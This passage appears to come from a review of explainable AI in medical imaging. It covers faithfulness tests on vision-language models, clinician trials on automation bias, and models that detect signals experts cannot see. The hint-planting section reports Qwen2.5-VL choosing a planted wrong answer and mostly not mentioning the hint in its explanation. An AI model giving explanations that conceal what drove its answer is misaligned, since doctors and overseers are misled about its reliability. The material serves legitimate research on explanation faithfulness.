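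### Editing the model's reasons

Researchers can also alter the reasons and see whether the answer follows. Bhowal, Gir Mahanta and colleagues (2026), in *Position, Not Provenance*, did this with two medical vision-language models, LLaVA-Med and MedGemma, on 1,000 questions each about radiology images. Suppose a model writes that there is a mass in the right lung and answers "yes" to the question of whether the mass is on the right. The researchers have another model change "right" to "left" in the text and nothing else. If the answer depends on the written reason, it should now be "no". Their score is the share of such edits after which the answer changed to the one that the edited text implied:

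$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{answers that changed as the edit implied}}{\text{edits that should have changed the answer}}$$

The result depended on how the edited text reached the model. When the researchers presented it as evidence from outside, the score was 33.3% for LLaVA-Med and 55.9% for MedGemma. When they inserted it as if the model had just written it, the scores rose to 73.5% and 61.6%. With this second method, the written reasons influenced most answers, but roughly a quarter to two fifths of answers didn't follow the text. Rewording the text without changing its medical content altered few answers (1.7% and 2.8%), so the effect wasn't just sensitivity to phrasing.

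Both models' answers were least likely to follow edits that changed the side, left or right, named in the written reason. The side was therefore the detail least closely tied to the answer, although a radiologist would probably be reassured by a written reason that names the correct side.

The researchers also replaced the scan with a plain grey image. Both models then followed the edited text more often, which suggests that the real scan had sometimes kept them from doing so. An answer that follows its written reason can still be wrong, because the reason may describe something that isn't in the scan.

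### Planting a misleading hint

Another way to test written reasons is to plant a hint that points to a wrong answer and check whether the model mentions it. Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What They Say*, did this with pictures of coloured shapes instead of medical images. They used 50 pictures on which the model Qwen2.5-VL had named the colour correctly without a hint. When they added marks pointing to a wrong colour, the model chose that colour in 44 cases, and in 40 of these it didn't mention the marks. A reader of those 40 explanations would have had no sign that the marks had changed the answer.

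When the researchers added a sentence endorsing the same wrong colour, the model's answers got worse, but its explanations became more open. It chose the wrong colour in 49 cases, and only 6 of those explanations mentioned no hint. Another 35 mentioned the sentence but not the marks, so a reader who discounted the sentence might still have believed that the rest of the explanation came from the picture.

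Asking the model to be open about the hints didn't help much either. On 40 of the pictures with both hints, Rahimiakbar and colleagues told the model to give its visual evidence and acknowledge any hints. Wrong answers that didn't mention a hint fell from 6 to 0, but the model still chose the wrong colour 39 times, as often as before. On a set of recoloured photographs, the same request increased the share of answers that followed the hints from 83% to 95%.

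## Experiments on clinicians' decisions: do explanations help them catch a wrong model?

Even an unfaithful explanation could be useful if it helped doctors notice the model's mistakes. Researchers can test this by comparing doctors' decisions with a reference standard. The main danger is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong. The opposite problem is under-reliance, ignoring advice that is right.

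### Why average accuracy is not enough

To find out whether an explanation protects against wrong advice, researchers show clinicians cases where the AI is right and cases where it is wrong, with and without the explanation, and report accuracy separately for each combination. If $p$ is the share of cases in which the AI is right, the clinicians' overall accuracy is

$$A = p\,A_{\text{right}} + (1-p)\,A_{\text{wrong}}$$

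Most models are right most of the time, so the first term dominates. Here is a made-up example with 100 chest X-rays, where the AI labels 80 correctly:

| The radiologist sees | Her correct answers when the AI is right | Her correct answers when the AI is wrong | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label only | 72 of 80 (90%) | 12 of 20 (60%) | 84% |
| The label and a heatmap | 78 of 80 (97.5%) | 8 of 20 (40%) | 86% |

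The heatmap has only made the radiologist follow the AI more often. This slightly improves the result in the last column, but she now catches 8 of the AI's 20 errors instead of 12. If the same AI were right in only half of cases at another hospital, her accuracy would be 75% with the label and about 69% with the heatmap.

Real specialists can show the same split. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, Sümer, Huber and colleagues (2025) asked 31 medical geneticists to make diagnoses from 18 photographs of faces, first alone and then with AI. The researchers chose the photographs so that the AI was right about two thirds of them. One group saw only the AI's probabilities for each diagnosis, while the other also saw a heatmap and scores for how much the eyes, nose and mouth had counted.

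Among geneticists who saw only the AI's probabilities, accuracy rose by 5.6 percentage points on average, with a gain of 19.0 points when the AI was right and a loss of 21.3 points when it was wrong. Among those who also saw explanations, the gain was 14.6 points and the loss 20.5, so the explanations gave almost no protection against the AI's errors. They may have caused some doubt, since confidence fell further after wrong predictions in the group that saw them. Only 13 people were in that group, so the study could have missed a modest benefit.

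### A biased model and heatmaps that show the bias

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) tested heatmaps in conditions where they were more likely to help. The study included deliberately biased models, such as one that rated pneumonia as likely whenever a patient was 80 or older, and the heatmaps for these models highlighted irrelevant parts of the image. If doctors can use an explanation to notice that a model relies on a shortcut, they should be able to do so here.

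The participants were 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. As Michigan Engineering describes the design, they saw real X-rays of patients with respiratory failure, along with the AI's ratings for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Half of the participants, chosen at random, also received explanations. Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The AI changed it as follows:

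| Model | Without heatmap | With heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The researchers estimated that heatmaps improved clinicians' results with the biased models by 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), which was not statistically significant. The heatmaps may have been useless, or they may have recovered more than half of the loss. Even if they recovered that much, the clinicians would have done better without the biased AI.

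This is stronger evidence against relying on the expert's check than a low score for a heatmap method would be, because the heatmaps contained the warning and existing medical knowledge was enough to recognise it. However, most hospital clinicians are not radiologists, and radiologists might have noticed more.

In *Care to Explain?*, Prinster and colleagues (2024) compared two types of explanation for simulated AI advice on chest X-rays. One marked the relevant part of the X-ray, and the other showed a similar X-ray from an earlier patient. The participants were 220 physicians in radiology, internal medicine or emergency medicine. When the advice was correct, the physicians were right in 92.8% of cases with the marked region and 85.3% with the similar X-ray. When the advice was wrong, they were right in 23.6% and 26.1% of cases, respectively.

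Neither type of explanation did much to protect physicians from wrong advice. When the AI was wrong, about three quarters of their diagnoses were wrong too. The study had no group without explanations, so it doesn't show that the explanations caused these errors. Marked regions were more persuasive. Physicians sided with the advice faster when they saw them, whether or not the advice was correct, although they didn't rate this type as more useful.

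The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a larger experiment with a similar result, in which 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions. The researchers had designed the explanations by hand, but neither heatmaps nor heatmaps with numerical descriptions reduced the radiologists' reliance on wrong suggestions. The review also cites an eye-tracking study in which physicians looked at heatmaps no more when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe. If doctors generally behave this way, improving the heatmap method may not help much.

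### What the heatmap adds to the answer

Studies that compare doctors working alone with doctors who receive both an AI's answer and a heatmap can make the heatmap look more useful than it is, because the answer alone may improve accuracy. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports an experiment by Jin and colleagues that added the two separately. Each of 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours on 25 MRI scans, first alone, then with the AI's prediction, and finally with a heatmap as well. Average accuracy was 82.5%, 87.7% and 88.5%, respectively.

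The heatmap added 0.8 points, or one extra correct scan for every five surgeons, and this gain was not statistically significant. The surgeons always saw the heatmap last, so even this gain could be due to looking at the scan again. The heatmaps led surgeons to change some decisions, but 31% of those changes were wrong.

The heatmaps were made with SmoothGrad, which neurosurgeons had rated highest in Jin and colleagues' earlier comparison but which did very badly on artificial tumours. A more faithful heatmap might have done better. But Jin and colleagues thought the problem was that the heatmaps didn't describe clinical features or include reasons that would have helped surgeons recognise a wrong prediction, so most of the improvement came from surgeons adopting the AI's answers.

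Named concepts provide some of what those heatmaps lacked. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) tested a system that marked regions of a skin lesion and named the features dermatologists use. Compared with AI predictions alone, these explanations increased the dermatologists' confidence in their diagnoses and their trust in the system, but didn't significantly improve diagnostic accuracy. Greater confidence helps only if it increases mainly when the diagnosis is right. Otherwise, a doctor may skip a biopsy she would have ordered when she was less sure.

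More detail can even make clinicians less accurate. In a breast cancer study summarised in the systematic review, researchers showed 28 clinicians the AI's confidence, then where it located the tumour, then a more elaborate version with both. The clinicians were less accurate with the detailed explanations than with the simplest AI output, and they found the explanations harder to understand. Their trust didn't change, so a questionnaire about trust would not have revealed either problem.

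Researchers gave 45 physicians in an emergency department AI predictions with Grad-CAM heatmaps while they read chest X-rays for COVID-19 as part of their routine work. The model was highly accurate, but according to the review, the physicians' diagnoses didn't change. Laboratory studies may miss this problem because they ask participants to pay attention to the AI. The result is weak evidence on whether heatmaps could help physicians catch errors, because there was no sign that they acted on the AI's advice at all. The review mentions another deployment, across three centres, where diagnoses did improve.

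### Explanations in the doctor's own terms

A radiologist may find it easier to disagree with a statement about a lung nodule than with a red area on a heatmap. In *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model*, Gallée, Lisson and colleagues (2024) tested a model that describes nodules in radiologists' terms. It scores properties such as roundness, margin sharpness and spiculation (spikes extending into the surrounding tissue), and it can add typical example images for each property.

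Six radiologists judged 36 nodules. For 12 nodules, they saw only the model's estimate of how malignant the nodule was. For another 12 they also saw the scores, and for the remaining 12 they saw the estimate, scores and examples. The model's estimate was wrong for half of the nodules in each set.

The radiologists did best with the fullest explanations when the model was right, but did worse with them than with the estimate alone when it was wrong. Scores without examples made little difference when the model was wrong. The radiologists' confidence in wrong predictions tended to rise as the explanations became more detailed. Most still said the scores had helped them determine malignancy.

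The radiologists saw only a single flat image of each nodule, although they normally examine nodules in three dimensions. Gallée and colleagues think this may have made them easier to influence. With only six participants, the result is tentative. But all six knew what a spiculated nodule looks like, so the result counts against the idea that explanations in familiar terms are enough to help clinicians catch a wrong model.

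Written reasons can have a stronger effect, at least on people without medical training. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 lay people to distinguish melanomas from harmless moles. Each person judged 12 photographs, and the AI was right about ten. The participants saw the AI's prediction and confidence, either alone or with one of three explanations. Accuracy changed by these percentage points:

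| Explanation | AI right | AI wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar cases | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written reason | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written reasons ranked first on average and last when the AI was wrong, and the whole order is reversed between those two columns. Compared with a bare prediction, a written reason added 4.8 points when the AI was right and subtracted a further 6.5 points when it was wrong. It therefore improved the average only if the AI was right in more than $6.5/(4.8+6.5)$, or about 58%, of cases.

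The written reasons rarely cited signs that were entirely absent. More often, they applied a real criterion to a feature that was unclear or only partly present. In one example, the AI misclassified an unusual but harmless mole as a melanoma, and the reason given was that one half didn't match the other. Asymmetry is a real warning sign of melanoma, so this reason would reassure a reader who knew the criterion but not how to apply it.

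Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care doctors on a wider range of skin diseases, with different results. The doctors coped with wrong AI advice when it came with a written reason. But MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that written reasons improved their accuracy less than any other explanation method did. The doctors may have been harder to persuade in general, which would protect them from wrong advice but also limit their gains from correct advice.

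The resilience is also difficult to measure because the task was so hard. Without AI, the doctors named the correct disease first in only 11.5% of cases, so wrong advice could not lower their average accuracy by much. The resilience did not hold when the doctors saw the AI's suggestion before making their own diagnosis. They then did worse on the cases it got wrong, just as the lay people did.

### When a source seems to support the wrong answer

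Linking written advice to sources is one way to make it easier to check. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built CORA, a system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites them in its answers. Forty-six physicians in dermatology answered 16 written questions each, first alone and then after seeing CORA's answer and sources. They also judged whether each source supported the answer, and were told to do so regardless of whether they believed the answer was correct.

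Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The more interesting results concern cases in which CORA could have changed the outcome:

| Situation | At least one source seemed to support CORA | No source seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong at first, CORA right: physician adopted the right answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Physician right at first, CORA wrong: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

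Physicians almost always resisted a wrong answer when no source seemed to support it, but they gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases when a source did. So checking the sources helped only when the check gave the right result. In almost half of the cases in the second row, a source appeared to support a wrong answer.

The experiment used written questions rather than images, and it doesn't prove that the sources changed the physicians' minds. Chanda and colleagues didn't randomly assign supportive and unsupportive sources, and a physician who already doubted her answer may have been more likely both to see support in a source and to switch. They also didn't test CORA giving the same answers without sources. Still, a physician who thinks she has verified a wrong answer is worse off than one who knows she hasn't checked it.

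### The Munich trial

The most encouraging result for written reasons comes from a randomised trial with 101 US radiologists, led by researchers in Munich and Karlsruhe and reported in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026). LMU München's press release, *Medizinische Diagnosen*, reports that accuracy was 12.2 percentage points higher with step-by-step reasons than without AI, and that these reasons helped readers recognise errors.

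Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge, a collection of teaching cases. Every case had a short description and at least one CT or MRI image, and the radiologists typed their diagnoses instead of choosing from a list. One group worked without AI. The others received GPT-4 output in one of three forms: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis.

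The step-by-step group did best, with an advantage of 12.2 points over the group without AI (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). That includes the benefit of receiving a diagnosis at all, so the better comparison is with the group that saw a single diagnosis. The advantage over that group was 7.2 points (0.3 to 14.2), and the advantage over the group that saw a list was 9.7 points.

But the groups also received different advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its steps and in 75% when it gave a single diagnosis. Radiologists followed correct advice about nine times out of ten. After wrong advice, at most about 70% rejected it, and not all of those would have found the correct diagnosis. One more correct suggestion in 20 cases could therefore account for roughly 1 to 4.5 of the 7.2 points.

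Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the two effects. In a statistical model that accounted for whether the diagnoses and explanations were correct, the step-by-step group still had a significant advantage. But when they looked only at cases where the advice was equally right or equally wrong in all three AI groups, the advantage was no longer significant. In those cases, accuracy was 94.0% with step-by-step reasons, 89.6% with a single diagnosis and 95.8% with a list. They point out that this comparison excludes cases in which the AI made a larger difference. It also leaves less data, so a real benefit could have gone undetected.

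The trial's evidence on catching errors is weaker than the press release implies. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, the radiologists followed the advice this often:

| Form of advice | Share who followed the wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 30.6% |
| Step-by-step reasons | 30.4% |
| List of five diagnoses (first one wrong) | 80.0% |

Step-by-step reasons seemed to protect clinicians from following a wrong diagnosis better than a list did, but no better than a single diagnosis. When the single diagnosis was wrong but the brief text with it was correct, only 25.0% followed the diagnosis. According to the press release, terse answers can encourage misplaced trust, but these figures support this only for lists. The step-by-step figure is based on only four wrong diagnoses.

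The step-by-step reasons did better at persuading radiologists to accept correct diagnoses. When the diagnosis was right but the explanation contained an error, 94.0% followed the diagnosis, compared with 81.2% for a single diagnosis. When the explanation was also correct, the two groups were almost equal, at 90.8% and 90.1%. Accepting more correct diagnoses improves accuracy, but it doesn't suggest that the radiologists were checking the reasoning carefully.

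The trial is good evidence that detailed written advice can help radiologists, who did much better with it than without AI. It also shows that detailed reasons don't always increase automation bias, although they did among lay people judging moles. But it provides little evidence that radiologists catch more of the model's errors with step-by-step reasons than with a bare diagnosis. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any of the four groups, so the errors radiologists corrected did not make up for the correct suggestions they rejected.

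### Brain scans and the cost of ignoring good advice

Relying too little on AI can sometimes do more harm than automation bias. *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial in *The Lancet Digital Health* in which 50 radiologists and 75 less experienced readers checked the same 50 head CT scans for bleeding in three separate sessions: without AI, with a prediction, and with a prediction and marks on the scan. *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024) has a matching design and appears to be an earlier report of the same experiment.

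Gaube and colleagues found that ignoring correct advice harmed performance more than following wrong advice. This can happen even if readers are fairly good at recognising correct advice, because there is much more of it. The AI was right about 40 of the 50 scans, so ignoring 10% of its correct advice would cause four errors, while following 30% of its wrong advice would cause three.

*Calibrating Reliance* reports a similar pattern in simulations with more than 300 medical professionals and tasks ranging from knee MRI to endoscopy. Ignoring the AI was more common and more consequential than following it too readily. On average, AI advice improved accuracy by only two percentage points.

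Gaube and colleagues report that the marks in the brain scan trial reduced under-reliance and improved performance, especially on difficult scans with bleeding. Yesil gives an odds ratio of 1.84 for accurate advice with marks compared with no AI. For example, a reader who was right in 80% of cases without AI would be right in 88% with accurate, marked advice (odds of 7.36 to 1 instead of 4 to 1).

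This figure includes the benefit of the AI's correct answer, so it shouldn't all be credited to the marks. It also applies only to accurate advice. A mark on a small bleed can show a radiologist something she had overlooked, which is valuable in an emergency, but an overall gain doesn't show whether a mark on healthy tissue makes her reject a wrong answer.

### Whether the reader can check the reason

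In the trials with the clearest benefits, readers could compare the explanation with the image using knowledge they already had. Spitzer and colleagues estimate that a standard radiology textbook contains enough information to answer 80% of their cases. According to LMU München, the step-by-step reasons described features of the image, clinical clues and grounds for excluding other diagnoses. If the text mentions a fluid-filled cyst, a radiologist can look for one. On a head scan, she can judge whether the marked spot looks like blood.

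The heatmaps shown to the neurosurgeons did not specify which feature indicated a high grade, so the neurosurgeons had nothing specific to reject. The lay people in Xu and colleagues' study, by contrast, were given specific written claims about a mole but lacked the experience to judge them.

This account of why results differ is plausible, but it's based on comparing trials with different tasks, readers and models. It also doesn't explain some failures. The radiologists in Gallée and colleagues' study knew the properties of the nodules and still did worse with full explanations when the model was wrong. Many of the clinicians in Jabbour's study apparently didn't act on heatmaps that pointed to the wrong places.

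Even the Munich trial supports this account less than it first appears to. Every wrong diagnosis in the step-by-step group came with a faulty explanation, yet the radiologists still followed the wrong diagnosis in 30.4% of readings. An explanation probably has to be checkable to help a doctor catch errors, but she also has to make the effort to check it, and a wrong explanation has to look wrong to her when she does.

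Designs that force clinicians to make a comparison may help with the effort it requires. One small study in the systematic review showed 16 clinicians similar cases in a way that deliberately slowed their decisions, and their accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. Another gave ten clinicians arguments for and against a diagnosis, which improved their accuracy and their ability to trust the AI when trust was warranted. Both studies are too small to establish how well this works, but their designs address the effort of comparison more directly than a clearer heatmap would.

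No such design can give clinicians knowledge they lack. Suppose a model detects cancer from a fine texture that doctors don't know is a sign of disease, and its explanation correctly names the texture. A radiologist may be able to confirm that the texture is there, but not that it indicates cancer. If another patient has a harmless texture that the model mistakes for the same sign, the explanation will look just as unfamiliar to her.

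A clinician who can't assess a model's explanation has to rely on how often the model is right. To do better than the model alone, she would have to tell which of its answers are wrong, and the explanation gives her no way to do that.

Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, argue that step-by-step text makes a model seem to reason, and that people in this position hand difficult judgements to it if they also believe it knows more than they do. They want developers to stop offering such reasons to users. They did not test their argument in an experiment, and they don't claim that the text always increases deference. In the Munich trial, radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasons as without them. But those radiologists could check most of the cases from textbook knowledge, so the trial is weak evidence about cases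 they couldn't check.

None of these experiments tested the condition directly. GPT-4 was more accurate than the radiologists in Munich, but a model can be more accurate because it applies familiar knowledge more consistently. Xu and colleagues compared people with different amounts of medical knowledge, but the lay people and the doctors had different tasks. They also gave the doctors' task to 320 medical students. Comparing the students with the doctors is a fairer test of expertise, but it still doesn't separate signs that readers know from signs that they don't.

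Researchers could directly test whether the benefit of explanations depends on what doctors already know. They would teach a random half of the doctors a little-known sign with a proven link to a disease, then show all of them correct and incorrect AI advice based on that sign, with and without explanations. If the explanations helped only the trained doctors to reject the wrong advice, that would be good evidence that the benefit does depend on prior knowledge.

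## Models that use signals experts do not know: discoveries and shortcuts

Neural networks can usually tell from a photograph of the retina whether it belongs to a man or a woman, which ophthalmologists can't do. Another network learned to predict from knee X-rays whether a patient avoids refried beans. The retinal networks appear to use real differences between men's and women's eyes, while the knee network must have used a coincidence in the data, since nobody thinks eating beans changes the knee. A doctor could not have worked out from the heatmaps which signal was real and which was a coincidence.

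### What it means to exceed the experts

A model may beat doctors at a task they do every day, with both judged against answers from an independent source. The ECG network for atrial flutter did this on diagnoses established by an invasive study of the heart rather than by anyone's reading of the ECG.

A model may also predict something that no doctor tries to read from the image, such as sex from the retina. The reference standard is then a record or a questionnaire, and there is no meaningful human score to compare with, because doctors have no reason to practise the task. Accurate predictions show that the image contains the information, but not that the model is better at medicine.

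In other studies, experts supply the labels for both training and testing, so the study can't show that a model exceeds them. Suppose a panel of radiologists labels 1,000 X-rays as normal or abnormal and is right about 900. A model that copies the panel scores 100%, while a model that is right about every patient scores 90%, because it disagrees with the panel on the 100 X-rays the panel got wrong. Models that are more accurate than the panel could exist, since a network trained on labels with random mistakes can partly average out the mistakes, but this test can't identify them. If a model agrees with the panel more often than a single radiologist does, that shows only that its labels are closer to the panel's, not that they are more accurate.

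Sometimes the experts' rule even defines the diagnosis, so no network can outdo it. Sau and Ng (2023), in *The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare*, mention first-degree heart block, which an ECG machine can report whenever a certain interval in the tracing exceeds 200 milliseconds. Diagnosing a heart that pumps too weakly is different, because doctors can check the answer with an ultrasound scan.

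### Heart disease in an ordinary ECG

Weak pumping of the heart is one of the best-tested examples of a condition whose ECG signs doctors tend to miss. Patients often have no symptoms, and a clinician reading the ECG in the standard way may see nothing wrong. Sau and Ng review a network that identified such patients with an AUC of 0.93. Other networks did well on conditions that doctors confirm by other means, such as an abnormally thick heart muscle (AUC 0.96). One network used ECGs with a normal rhythm to predict who would develop atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm, within five years (AUC 0.91).

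A randomised trial then tested the network for weak pumping with 120 primary care teams and 22,641 patients. Teams with access to it diagnosed the condition in 2.1% of patients, compared with 1.6% for the other teams. They didn't order significantly more ultrasound scans, so they seem to have been better at choosing which patients to scan. This is good evidence that the signal is real and useful, although Sau and Ng point out that nobody has yet shown that patients do better as a result.

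The explanations contributed much less. According to Sau and Ng, these networks use both features that clinicians recognise and features that nobody had described. Sau and Ng consider heatmaps better suited to detecting when a model relies on the wrong part of its input than to explaining what it does. The heatmaps in the atrial flutter study had the same limitation.

### Sex from retinal photographs

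In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017) trained networks on retinal photographs from 284,335 people. They tested the networks on 12,026 other people from UK Biobank, a large British health study, and 999 patients from a US screening service for diabetic eye disease. In the British group, the networks estimated age with an average error of 3.26 years, compared with 7.06 years for always guessing the average age. They predicted sex with an AUC of 0.97 in both groups.

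Poplin and colleagues produced the heatmaps with smaller, less powerful networks, one trained for each prediction, rather than with the networks that achieved these results. If the large network predicted sex from a detail that the small one did not use, the heatmap would not show it.

Three ophthalmologists then looked at 100 heatmaps for each prediction and ticked the features that the colour highlighted. They didn't know what the network was predicting, which was a sensible precaution, because a doctor who knows that the target is blood pressure expects to see blood vessels. They could tick more than one feature:

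| Prediction | Accuracy | Blood vessels | Optic disc | Nonspecific |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | AUC 0.97 | 71% | 78% | 50% |
| Smoking | AUC 0.71 | 91% | 25% | 38% |
| Systolic blood pressure | average error 11.35 mmHg (guessing the average: 14.57) | 98% | 14% | 54% |
| Body mass index | average error 3.29 (guessing the average: 3.62) | 1% | 6% | 99% |

The heatmaps highlighted blood vessels for several risk factors. Poplin and colleagues took this, together with the similar results in both groups of patients, as an encouraging sign that the predictions would generalise. But the predictions with the most medically sensible heatmaps weren't the most accurate. The prediction of smoking had an AUC of only 0.71, although 91% of its heatmaps highlighted the vessels. The prediction of sex had an AUC of 0.97, but its heatmaps most often highlighted the optic disc, where clinicians knew of no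 feature that distinguishes men from women. The heatmaps for body mass index were a better guide to accuracy, since they highlighted no particular area and the prediction was barely better than guessing.

The new signal was not obviously useful either. The network predicted heart attacks and similar events within five years directly from the photographs with an AUC of 0.70. A standard risk calculator reached 0.72, and adding the network's prediction did not improve it. Age alone gave 0.66, so much of the network's accuracy may have come from estimating people's ages.

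In *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (2021), Korot, Pontikos and colleagues repeated the sex prediction with software that requires no programming. Their model had an AUC of 0.93 and an accuracy of 86.5% on UK Biobank photographs. On 252 photographs from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, accuracy fell to 78.6%, compared with the 54% that always answering "female" would have achieved.

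The most informative result came from comparing Moorfields patients with and without disease of the fovea, the spot of sharpest vision. The model predicted sex correctly for 85.4% of those with a healthy fovea and 69.4% of those with a diseased one. Age didn't explain the difference. Korot and colleagues concluded that the model probably uses the fovea, which is reasonable, though an eye with a diseased fovea may also look different elsewhere. Their heatmaps instead suggested the optic nerve and the large vessels. Together, the two studies implicate the optic disc, the vessels and the fovea, the main landmarks of any retinal photograph. An ophthalmologist would look at the same places for almost any purpose, so she learns very little from this about how the networks recognise sex.

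The model was also right for 77.0% of 714 photographs that Korot and colleagues had set aside because specialists considered them too poor to assess. For one test photograph, the model's answer matched the genetic sex but counted as an error because the recorded sex was different. One photograph is too little to draw conclusions about the model, but it shows that even a reference standard as simple as recorded sex can be wrong.

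Other data confirm the signal but suggest that 0.97 is too high for ordinary patients. *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography* (Munk, Kurmann and colleagues, 2021) studied a mixed hospital population and found an AUC of 0.80 for photographs and 0.90 for three-dimensional OCT scans.

*Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* summarises work in which researchers explained part of the signal by measuring features that clinicians already knew, such as colour, the shape of the optic disc and the course of the vessels. Women's photographs had higher green and blue intensities, their discs were more oval, and one retinal artery ran closer to the fovea. A simple statistical formula combining such measurements reached an AUC of about 0.78 in young adults. A heatmap could have marked the disc correctly without showing whether its colour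 or its shape mattered. It remains unclear what else the networks use. The next section describes attempts to teach people to read sex from these images.

### Self-reported race from X-rays

Networks can also predict a patient's race with striking accuracy, but the search for an explanation failed. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. They treat race as a social category, not a biological one, and note that radiologists generally consider it almost impossible to identify from a medical image. On chest X-rays, the AUCs for Asian, Black and White patients ranged from 0.97 to 0.99 on test images from the same collection as the training images, and from 0.91 to 0.98 on images from other collections. The networks also worked on CT scans, mammograms and X-rays of the hand and neck,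 though less well on some of these.

The researchers then tested possible explanations one at a time by predicting race from the suspected cause without the image:

- Body mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55.
- The patients' diagnoses gave at most 0.61.
- Breast density and age together gave 0.61 for mammograms.
- Age, sex, disease and body build combined gave at most 0.65.

They also capped the brightness of the X-rays to remove most of the information about bone density, and the AUC for Black patients was still about 0.95. But when they trained a network on data with the same mix of diseases in each group, the AUC was only 0.75. Differences in disease may contribute more than the other tests suggest, or the rebalanced data may have been harder to learn from.

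Heatmaps did not reveal what the networks were using. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the paper, reports that five radiologists examined Grad-CAM heatmaps for the networks and that no part of the body consistently stood out. When the researchers covered the regions that the heatmaps marked, the published AUCs fell but stayed at 0.67 or above, so the networks could also find the information elsewhere in the images.

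A simpler experiment in the earlier version shows that the information is spread widely across the image. The researchers divided each chest X-ray into nine squares. Blacking out any one square left the AUC for recognising White patients at 0.90 or 0.91. Models trained on a single square achieved AUCs between 0.60 and 0.88. This redundancy, which Sigut and colleagues also suspected in retinal photographs, makes any single heatmap hard to judge.

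A network trained on X-rays filtered to leave only fine texture still predicted race accurately, although the radiologists on the team couldn't tell that the pictures were X-rays. An expert can hardly assess an explanation that points to part of an image she can't identify.

It is unclear whether this counts as a discovery. Gichoya and colleagues concede that a combination of features could be partly responsible, and they cite an earlier study of 1,296 patients' chest X-rays that found an AUC of only 0.66. They suggest that the way that study's network was trained may explain why its AUC was lower than theirs. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks could predict age and sex from ultrasound videos of the heart, and that these models worked at other institutions. Predictions of race were less accurate and transferred poorly, and the networks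 seemed to make them by recognising other characteristics that differ between the groups. Ultrasound and X-rays may contain different information, so these results don't refute the X-ray findings, but they are a reason not to assume that every accurate prediction of race has the same cause.

The practical worry is about networks that nobody trained to predict race. Banerjee and colleagues took a network trained to detect disease on chest X-rays, left its internal settings unchanged and trained only a new final layer to predict race. This layer identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.86. The disease network therefore contained information about race, though this doesn't prove that it used the information for its diagnoses. If it did, and missed disease in Black patients as a result, a radiologist looking at the same X-rays could not notice. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that human oversight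 is of limited use against this problem. Comparing error rates between groups of patients would reveal the missed disease without anyone having to see race in an image.

### Knee pain and a biased scale

A doctor may also reject a correct model because the scale she learned is incomplete. Radiologists grade osteoarthritis of the knee on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which comes from decades-old studies of white British patients. In the United States, Black patients report more knee pain than other patients with the same grade. The extra pain may come from outside the knee, for example from stress, or from damage in the knee that the scale doesn't measure.

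In 2021, US researchers tested these explanations on 4,172 people who had knee osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. They trained a network on 25,049 X-ray observations, using the patients' own pain scores as labels instead of radiologists' grades. A network trained on the grades would have missed whatever the grading scale leaves out.

On 1,295 patients whose data they had held back, Black patients' average pain score was 10.6 points worse than other patients'. The researchers calculated how much of this gap remained between patients whose knees looked equally bad, first according to the radiologists' grade and then according to the network:

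| Comparison | Remaining gap in pain score | Share of the gap explained |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 10.6 | |
| Same radiologists' grade | 9.7 | 9% |
| Same network score | 6.1 | 43% |

The network explained almost five times as much of the gap as the radiologists' grade did. It also explained more of the differences in pain between income and education groups.

The findings on race raise the suspicion that the network simply recognised Black patients and predicted more pain for them. The researchers answered that, among patients of the same race, the network's score still predicted pain better than the radiologists' grade did. The network therefore did more than recognise race, but recognising race may still have contributed to its predictions.

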